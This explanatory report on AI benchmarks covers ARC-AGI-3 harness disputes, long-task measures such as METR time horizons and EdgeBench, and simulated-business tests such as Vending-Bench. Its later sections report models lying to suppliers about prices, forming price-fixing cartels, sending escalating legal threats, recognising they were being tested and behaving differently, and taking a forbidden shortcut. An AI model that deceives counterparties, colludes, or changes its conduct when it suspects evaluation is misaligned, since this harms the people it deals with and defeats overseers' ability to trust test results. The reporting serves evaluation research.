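| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning before each move helped a lot with the Standard harness but hardly mattered with the adapter. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), the journalist Ana Maria Constantin points out that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

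This does not mean that the adapter did the reasoning, because Astra may have worked things out internally or in its visible replies. If the "none" setting switched off private reasoning, the adapter had little private reasoning to keep, and most of the benefit probably came from the fuller record of play.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin objects that the first number comes from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness, and that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. She also reports that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch. The foundation now labels every score on its leaderboard with the name of the harness.

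There are good arguments for both harnesses. A person playing one of the games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that deletes a model's thoughts gives it a handicap that the human testers did not have. But deciding what to remember is part of learning a new game, and the Standard harness tests that. It is also the same for every company, while each adapter is different and preserves reasoning that the testers cannot see.

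With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said on OpenAI's launch page that this was effectively human parity on the benchmark. People are still far cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

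### The rules Astra wrote

Astra kept short notes on each game in its own symbolic shorthand. One note, for a game called s5i5, began "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…". It recorded the level, the direction a central hub was facing and the lengths of the moving parts. Astra also noted what each control did, so that it could plan a sequence of moves before making them. A similar note for the block game might read "U right = D left, unless wall".

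These notes are better evidence of reasoning than a score alone, because they are close to something earlier models failed to produce: a general rule drawn from the effects of single actions. However, s5i5 is a public game, so Astra may have seen it in training. Testers could check whether Astra relies on its notes, for example by changing "left" to "right" in one and seeing whether the next plan makes the matching mistake. The Standard harness would suit this experiment because it mainly carries the notes from one turn to the next.

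The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI systems need explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says he feels vindicated that Astra builds such models during some of its most impressive work. But he thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how Astra produces the notes.

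### Smaller models in the competition

The foundation also runs a yearly competition on a separate set of private games. Each entry has up to nine hours on a single graphics processor with no internet access, so it can't use models such as Astra. Competitors build systems around smaller models that anyone can download.

The final results came out on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and that nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Tufa Labs had also won a mid-year prize with a system called The Duck. According to ARC Prize, The Duck turned each game's state into Python variables, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model played by writing and running code. The model could view the board as a picture or as text, or zoom in on a region.

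The Duck's results are relevant to the dispute about harnesses. The system constantly deleted its oldest messages, which OpenAI had blamed for some of Sol's trouble, yet it beat every other entry, perhaps because it could store in its code what it had learned. Tufa Labs also found that hand-made tools lowered the score and that the system did better when the model improvised.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry. Its agents test each idea about a game with a short batch of actions, then record confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code in files they can consult after the original messages are gone. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, and Frieder attributes the result to many small improvements rather than to any single one.

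Alexis Fox, who had worked on the Duke harness, and co-authors won the competition's prize for best paper. Their method stores everything the model has seen and done, and lets the model search that record with code. Like the files in Frieder's system, the record helps the model find evidence but does not give it the rules of the game.

Commercial models had also improved since September. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard harness score, at 81.2%. The competition entries played different games, so their scores do not show that a small model with good tools is better than Astra without them.

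### Reasoning, practice or help with memory

Exact recall cannot explain much of Astra's success, because the test games were private and a winning sequence of moves can be long. Astra also took few actions, which is evidence against blind search. It must have learned a good deal about each game while playing it.

Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. *ARC-AGI-3* warned that developers could generate many games like those in the test and train a model on them. The public games had been available for more than five months when Astra came out, and Gemini's knowledge of ARC's colour code suggests that material about these tests easily gets into training data.

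To detect such problems, the foundation tracks the gap between scores on public and private games. The gap is hard to interpret because the foundation has given conflicting accounts of which games are harder. In its April paper, it says the public games are easier than the private ones, but in the November version of its testing policy, it says they are harder than the private games used for commercial models. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones, which fits the April account. Whichever account is right, practice on thousands of similar games could raise both scores and leave the gap unchanged.

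Even with practice, success would take more than imitation. A model could learn from other games to test each key, write down the rule and check it before planning. It would still have to discover that the two blue blocks move in opposite directions, since no stored answer contains that fact. However, if Astra has played a vast number of grid games, it may be good at finding the kinds of rules they usually have and much worse at finding others.

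The Schema and Retrodict harnesses direct the model to propose rules and test them against the evidence, so their designers supply part of the method. The Provider Adapter mainly helps the model remember. By default, the foundation also gives models no extra tools, such as the ability to run code. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% with the Standard harness is therefore good evidence that Astra itself was better than Sol at learning these games. The further rise to 99.9% suggests that most of Astra's remaining failures came from losing track of what it had learned.

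ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not claim that it is artificial general intelligence. The games are small, each has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Marcus also considers the result impressive but not proof of general intelligence, and expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a player to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

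## Long tasks and learning from experience

Tasks longer than the ARC games give a model even more to keep track of, and they require other abilities too. A clerk who copies a thousand invoices into a database needs reliable execution, which means getting every step right. If invoice 900 depends on a discount mentioned in invoice 12, the clerk also needs memory. And a clerk who works out from rejected entries that the month must come before the day has learned from experience.

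Of the abilities a long task tests, learning is the most useful for telling reasoning from imitation. Accurate execution is weaker evidence, because a calculator executes perfectly without reasoning and a person who reasons well can still lose count. But long tests usually give a single overall score, so a low score could come from slips, forgetting or a failure to learn.

### How small errors add up

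The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on another peg. The player has to clear the smaller disks away, move the largest, and put the smaller ones back on top, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. A puzzle with *n* disks needs 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks.

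If a model gets each move right with probability *p* and never repairs a mistake, it solves the ten-disk puzzle with probability *p*^1023. The table shows this probability for three values of *p*.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

At 99.9% accuracy per move, success falls from 77% to 2% as the puzzle grows from 8 disks to 12. On a graph, this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the model is equally accurate on every move. Small improvements in accuracy raise success just as sharply. A model that catches and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes cuts its error rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, and its success on ten disks rises from 36% to 90%.

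### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on steadily larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Models that reason in writing before they answer, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well on medium-sized puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on large ones. Near that point they also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers took this as a sign of basic limits in the models' reasoning.

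Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test itself caused some of the failures. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, too few for a 15-disk solution, which needs roughly 330,000 if each move takes about ten. In another puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. This puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the researchers still counted the models' answers to those versions as failures.

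The second objection is clearly right about the larger river puzzles. The first explains less, because the solution to a ten-disk puzzle takes only about 10,000 tokens and the models were failing at around that size. Compounding error could explain those failures, since a model with 99.5% accuracy per move would solve 86% of five-disk puzzles but only 0.6% of ten-disk ones. It would also explain why the algorithm didn't help, because a model can know the method and still make mistakes. However, it doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

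Lawsen also found that models could write a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle. This shows that they had learned the method, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model that only imitates could reproduce it.

A different result from the Apple study is better evidence of imitation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could usually solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. The number of moves therefore cannot explain the failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few river puzzles of this size in training. However, the river puzzle also requires the solver to search for the right moves, while the Tower of Hanoi can be solved with a simple procedure.

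Sinha, Arun and colleagues separated execution from planning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to look up a few words at a time and keep a running total. The models had nothing to plan and no facts to recall. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones made no mistakes at the start. Accuracy per step also fell over time, partly because the models' earlier mistakes led to new ones. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes. Reasoning before each answer largely prevented this, and GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps.

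Even a small model can execute a very long task with enough outside help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used one to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They asked for each move separately and had several copies of the model vote on it. The software supplied the strategy and passed along the position of the disks, so the result shows reliable execution but not planning or memory.

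*LongCoT* tests longer chains of written reasoning with 2,500 problems in subjects such as chemistry and chess. Leading models can manage each step on its own, but GPT-5.2 solved only 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. The benchmark's designers attribute the failures to weak reasoning over long chains, including planning. However, occasional mistakes on single steps could produce similar scores. A model that got each step right 99.5% of the time would finish about 8% of 500-step chains without an error.

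### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures length by the time a skilled person needs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, professionals first attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve to the results:

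log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is 0 and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 0.6, the model should succeed on 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

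A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each of these tasks had been a coin toss, six attempts would have given the same result on only about 3% of them. Random slips therefore cannot explain most of GPT-5's failures, and some tasks must have needed something it did not have.

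METR also doesn't count a long list of short tasks as a long task. It treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added longer and more open-ended tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that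 models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if those times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 or 92 hours.

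The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

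A model's horizon can grow without the model getting better at handling novelty. If random slips are the main obstacle, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish, even if the model learns nothing new. Practice on similar tasks can also lengthen the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had few tasks that take a few hours, and that many of those were cybersecurity contests. A company could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests.

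The November update also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks have no automatic check on the answer, so they are harder for companies to train models on. The results fit the view that the models' gains depend on practice, although tasks that require judgement are not necessarily new.

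In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Work inside a company is messier than benchmark tasks, and METR had already found that models do worse on messy tasks.

### The same board game again and again

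A time horizon shows what a model can finish, but not whether it improved while working. The research institute Epoch AI tests for this improvement with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Its benchmark, EBR-bench, covers the game's first five days, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and counts how many of 21 objectives the player achieves. The model plays repeatedly and can take notes. Only the last games count, so it can experiment in the earlier ones without lowering its score.

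Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games. All three stayed far below an expert who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. In this game, fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round and so had about 15 rounds a day. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost 2.1 cards a round and had fewer than 8 rounds a day. Random play lost 3.5 cards a round.

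The models also experimented very little. There are 32 basic types of deck, but each model used its most common type in at least half of its practice games. A detailed strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. So the models had trouble both finding good strategies and using the ones they were given.

Later models did much better. According to Epoch AI's page on its researcher Benjamin Ou, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The best human tester had used the same card. Epoch AI banned it in September because it let players avoid much of the planning the test was meant to measure.

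Astra's perfect scores alone do not show that it learned from playing, because it could have worked out how to use the card as soon as it read the card's text. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a control that helps separate such reasoning from learning. Some runs have ten games and others only two, with instructions to score well immediately. Epoch AI takes the better score from the last two games of each run, so the longer runs get no extra chances to be lucky. It counts the difference between the long and short runs as learning.

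In the summer, models achieved about as many objectives with ten games as with two, or fewer. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving five more with ten games in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. The July conclusion that models do not learn from this game is therefore out of date. The smaller gains call for some caution, because changing when the harness summarises the model's history had moved some models' scores by about as much, including a difference of nearly three objectives for GPT-5.5. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were similarly sensitive to memory settings.

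### Learning over 12 to 72 hours

*EdgeBench* (2026), published in July by ByteDance's Seed research team, covers many more kinds of work. Its 134 tasks include repairing large programs, analysing scientific data, proving theorems and playing games. Tasks with recorded estimates would take an expert 57 hours on average. The agent can test its work freely in its own workspace and submit it to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns feedback. Five models each attempted every task three times, for 12 hours each time, and some tasks continued for 28 or 72 hours.

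The average of the best scores so far followed a curve called a log-sigmoid, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)^*β*)

*S*max is the score the curve approaches, *t*mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and *β* sets how steep the rise is. For Claude Opus 4.8, the round values *S*max = 55 points, *t*mid = 0.8 hours and *β* = 1 closely match the measurements. The curve then gives 39.3 points after two hours, 45.8 after four and 51.6 after twelve. The measured scores were 39.0, 45.7 and 51.3, so most of the gain came early.

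The researchers explain the curve by treating a task as a network of small achievements, where reaching one helps the agent reach others. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, fastest in the middle, and slow again at the end because little remains to be achieved.

The fit was close, with an *R*² of 0.998 (1 would be perfect), and the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of a 12-hour run well. But three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, so the data supports the general shape more than this particular formula. Individual tasks also had long plateaus and sudden jumps that averaging smoothed out. The curve alone does not show learning, because it tracks the best score so far, which can never fall. Random attempts would also produce quick gains at first and slower ones later.

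To check whether luck explained the gain, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks both as one continuous run and as six separate two-hour attempts, with the harness erasing everything between attempts. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1, so having more chances to get lucky does not explain the whole gain. However, the continuous agent kept its unfinished work as well as its lessons, and a half-built program could give it a head start even if it remembered nothing about building it.

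The researchers also estimate that the speed of learning doubles about every three months. They chose 18 tasks on which models had similar scores on their first attempt, about 7 out of 100, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, released the previous September. Newer models did not always submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions improved the score.

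Matching the first attempts should reduce the effect of what models already know, but two models that start level can still differ in how much they know about what to try next, or in how fast they write working code. One EdgeBench task is to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational wave detected, which most models have probably read about. GPT-5.5 raised its best score on this task from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours by concentrating on the part that the judge's feedback showed was weakest. It may have worked out the repairs itself, or the feedback may have helped it recall the right method. The doubling also cannot go on for long, because no model can gain more than 100 points.

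### Why improvement is better evidence than a final score

A final score combines a model's initial knowledge with what it learned during the test. Two models may both finish a game at 15 objectives, but if one started at 14 and the other at 5, the second learned much more. What it discovered by playing is also hard to attribute to imitation, as with the hidden rules of the ARC games.

Measuring improvement over time can also separate learning from memory. When Opus 4.8 could keep up to a million tokens of history instead of 200,000, its average EdgeBench score was 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. More memory raised the score throughout but did not make the model improve faster over the last ten hours.

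A rising score still has several possible causes, and testers can check for them by changing one part of the test.

| Change | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Restart from nothing, with the same total time | Whether extra attempts alone explain the gain |
| Erase the notes and history but keep the unfinished work | Whether the agent relied on its lessons or on its head start |
| Give the notes to a fresh copy of the model | Whether the notes contain what the agent learned |
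| Return random feedback | Whether the agent used the results of its actions |
| Change a rule after the agent has improved | Whether it can revise what it learned |

Erasing an agent's notes is especially informative when each game starts afresh, because nothing else carries over if the harness also clears the history. If an agent that has risen from 5 objectives to 15 drops back to 5, its notes or history held what it had learned. If it stays at 15, the gain probably came from something else, such as easier games later in the run. Testers could also put one false rule in the notes. An agent that is learning should correct the rule when the game contradicts it, but outside auditors found that agents in EBR-bench often left contradictions in their notes.

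A flat score is harder to interpret. A model that works out a good strategy from the rulebook before its first game has little to gain from practice, but it may have reasoned better than one that needed ten games to find the same strategy. Testers therefore need tasks that leave room for improvement and in which the agent can learn important facts only by acting. Year-long business simulations are meant to meet both conditions.

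## Simulated businesses

A shopkeeper has many things to improve over a year, and has to trade to learn which suppliers deliver and what customers buy. Vending-Bench, a test from Andon Labs, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine and ranks models by how much money they make.

### How the vending machine works

Backlund and Petersson (2025) described the first version in *Vending-Bench*. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the vending machine. It uses a search engine to find wholesalers, then emails them to ask about products and place orders. GPT-4o writes the replies, using real information about each wholesaler. The goods reach a storeroom a few days later. The model then tells a second AI agent, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine's 12 slots, set prices and collect the cash.

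Sales follow a formula. For each product, GPT-4o chooses three numbers that the tested model cannot see: a reference price, the daily sales at that price, and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price changes. The simulation then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products in the machine, and adds some random noise.

Suppose a can of soda has a reference price of $2, sales of 10 a day at that price, and an elasticity of −1.5, so that each 1% added to the reference price cuts sales by 1.5%. At $2.50, 25% above the reference price, sales fall by 37.5% to 6.25 cans. If a can costs $1 wholesale, the daily profit drops from $10 to about $9.40. The best price, about $2.17, earns $10.21, so a model that charges the reference price gets 98% of the maximum. If the model still charges $2 but persuades the supplier to halve the wholesale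 price, its profit rises to $15, so with these invented numbers bargaining adds far more profit than finding the best price.

### The breakdowns of 2025

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the early models, finished with an average of $2,217.93 in cash and unsold stock over five runs. One person who knew nothing about the task beforehand played for five hours and finished with $844.05. Sonnet also identified the weekend rise in sales built into the simulation's formula, which the person missed. But in one run Sonnet sold nothing, and every model had runs that failed.

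Most of these collapses started with a small mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the model tried to fill the machine that morning, but the goods didn't arrive until later in the day. When the second agent reported that the goods weren't there, the model concluded that something had gone badly wrong. A person would probably have looked again the next day. Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported the $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime when it saw that the charges were continuing. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

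Those letters look a lot like imitation. Angry legal correspondence tends to escalate in a familiar way, and the models kept escalating without checking whether the goods had arrived late. In one run, though, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after giving up for hundreds of messages. It noticed the date on a delivery email, worked out that the goods had come after its failed attempt to stock the machine, and started selling again.

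Backlund and Petersson concluded that a growing history could not by itself explain the breakdowns. The harness gave the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, so older messages dropped out once this window was full, which could have disrupted sales. Sonnet's window filled on day 51 on average, but the model kept selling until day 102. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, before its window filled on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

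That correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its window until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. A breakdown long after the window fills could also come from forgetting, because the model starts to lose information once the window is full. The individual runs are better evidence. Sonnet's worst run lasted about 18 simulated days and went wrong because the model misread a delivery, which more memory would probably not have fixed. GPT-4o mini, the only model tested with different amounts of memory, did worse with more of it.

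### A harsher second version

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 and the daily fee but lasts a full simulated year, which takes a model between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or deliver something other than what they promised. Honest suppliers bargain hard too, deliveries run late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers may demand expensive refunds. The model has better tools for notes and reminders. According to its instructions, only its bank balance at the end of the year counts, so unsold stock is worth nothing.

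GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,514.70. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it.

| Model | Average balance after one year | Share of Carbon's balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 58% |
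| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 33% |

Each average comes from only five or six runs. Carbon leads Astra by $970, but the leaderboard lists a margin of $1,074 either way for Astra's result, so more runs could easily change the order of the top two.

According to Andon Labs, the best models all stay as active at the end of the year as at the start, and they buy their goods cheaply, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Staying active requires reliable execution, which the 2025 models lacked. Buying cheaply fits the soda example.

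These earnings are still modest. Carbon's balance works out to about $46 a day before the fee, or roughly four sales a day from each of 12 slots if every sale earns $1.

### How much could a good player earn?

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* repeats an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times Carbon's balance, and concludes that even the best models achieve only a small fraction of what a skilled person could.

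However, the $63,000 is a calculation. Andon Labs started with the most profitable products that models had found in early runs. It assumed that a good player could bargain suppliers down to half price and use the first 60 days of sales to work out the best way to stock the machine. This gave a profit of $206 a day for the remaining 302 days, or a little over $62,000.

The assumption about half-price goods has a large effect. In the soda example, a player who paid the full wholesale price would earn a third less. Andon Labs considers its assumptions cautious because real customers have talked its AI shopkeepers into giving things away, but this doesn't show that a person could do the same to simulated suppliers designed to resist. The only human result is $844.05 from the easier first version, where Sonnet's average was more than twice as high. The models may well score far below the best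 possible result, but that doesn't show that they score below people.

### The model that remembered the paper

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, finished twelfth with $9,628.48. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese summary of a post by Andon Labs, the model detected that it was being tested and remembered the Vending-Bench paper. It correctly recalled that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales.

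Fable 5.2 became suspicious of nearly everything. It interpreted a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and it doubted that the businesses it traded with were real. Its suspicion was partly justified. According to the benchmark's public description, suppliers may cheat or close, and customers may demand refunds at any time.

The model also traded timidly. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts. It bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It had trouble with its memory, and Andon Labs said the model's reluctance to take risks explained only part of the poor result.

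Ordinary weakness at bargaining might account for most of the gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. In the soda example, paying $1.40 a can instead of $1 cuts the daily profit from $10 to $6, a drop of 40%, and Fable 5.2 finished with 42% less than Gemini 4 Carbon. But the two causes are hard to separate. A model that thinks its suppliers are fake may see little point in haggling with them, and small orders are a sensible precaution against suppliers who cheat.

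Fable 5.2 placed twelfth on a leaderboard that already had 63 entries in September, and it earned 78% more than its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

Remembering the paper helped Fable 5.2 less than one might expect. The paper describes the form of the demand formula but not the numbers for each product, so the model still had to find those by trying different prices. Knowing the form should make this quicker, because if sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, two prices are enough to find the line, apart from the noise. But the soda example suggests that a perfect price matters little compared with a good supplier, and the model still had to negotiate with suppliers itself.

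The score reflected both Fable 5.2's skill at business and its guesses about the people testing it. We therefore cannot tell from the score of $9,628 whether the model would order more boldly in a real shop if it believed the money was real.

Testers could try to separate the two by changing what the model is told. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a different task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, and in 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.1's rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. It would also be harder to do the reverse in Vending-Bench and make a model stop suspecting that it is being tested.

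Suspecting a simulation may also raise a model's score. AI Engineer (2026), which organises a conference for software developers, summarises a talk in which Petersson described an earlier Fable model that considered refusing a refund for a faulty product. The model reasoned that the customer was simulated and could not be harmed. A model that recognises the simulation might therefore earn less because it is too cautious, or more because it treats customers worse. One remedy is to use real customers and money, as in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

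### Profit by deception

Several models made money by lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it deliberately made the number up. This excludes simple errors, which are common because models often misremember prices.

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda. It asked to pay $1.00, and the supplier refused. The model then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers.

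These lies took some thought, because the model had to consider what the supplier knew, choose a figure low enough to help but high enough to be believed, and keep the list of fake prices consistent. But inventing a rival offer is an old bargaining trick that a model could have read about many times. The trick may also work better in the simulation than in real life, because a simulated wholesaler can't call a competitor to check or warn other wholesalers about a dishonest customer.

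GPT-6 Astra earned more than all three of these models without ever lying, so lying was not necessary for a high score. Two models with the same balance may be equally capable but differ in honesty, which is why testers need to read the emails as well as the bank statement.

Vending-Bench Arena complicates this problem by putting several models' machines in the same place. The models can trade with one another or start price wars, but each has its own score. When GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 competed in September, GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games with an average of $10,530, and the others made about $8,000 each. Unlike the solo version, the Arena tests how a model responds to rivals, whose actions no formula determines.

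Rivals can also agree to stop competing. In July, Miranda (2026) reported in *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar* that Claude Opus 5 had formed cartels, lied to suppliers and betrayed other AIs. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing agreement in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 considered such agreements about thirty times and rejected them every time. A cartel raises a model's profit without the model understanding customers or suppliers any better, and its arena earnings depend partly on whether its rivals will join one.

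### Other simulated businesses

EconEvals, by Sara Fish and colleagues, separates some of the abilities that Vending-Bench combines. It uses three smaller problems: buying supplies within a budget, assigning workers to tasks, and setting prices. The model isn't told how its choices affect the results and has to find out over many rounds. Each problem has a known best answer, so it is possible to measure how close the model came, which can't be done for Vending-Bench. In the pricing problem, demand also shifts over time, so the best price changes. Of these tests, EconEvals comes closest to isolating learning by experiment, although it leaves out most of the complications of running a business.

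EcoGym has three simulated businesses: a vending operation, freelance work and an online platform that needs to keep its users. It can help check whether success in one kind of business carries over to another. No model came first in all three, which suggests that a high score in one business partly reflects skills or knowledge specific to it.

In YC-Bench, the model runs a start-up for a simulated year, hiring staff and choosing contracts. Some clients are dishonest, and a growing payroll makes early mistakes more expensive. Old messages disappear, so the model's own notes are its only long-term memory. Models that used their notes more tended to do better. Success therefore depends more on deciding what to remember and recognising bad clients from experience.

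MerchantBench includes the human comparison that Vending-Bench 2 lacks. Its best configuration reached 27.3% of the average human result. This is better evidence that models trail people than the $63,000 estimate, because people actually did the task. But the percentage is not a measure of relative intelligence, because small differences grow when a business reinvests its profits. A firm whose money grows 0.36 percentage points faster each day ends the year with nearly four times as much, so a gap as large as MerchantBench's could come from a small but constant disadvantage.

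### Would standard retail advice be enough?

Good advice for running a vending machine is easy to find, such as stocking popular drinks and snacks, charging about what other machines charge, asking several wholesalers for quotes, and reordering before a product runs out. A model that has read this advice could do well by following it every day for a year, with very little learning. Its main difficulty would be staying consistent, and the best models have largely overcome that.

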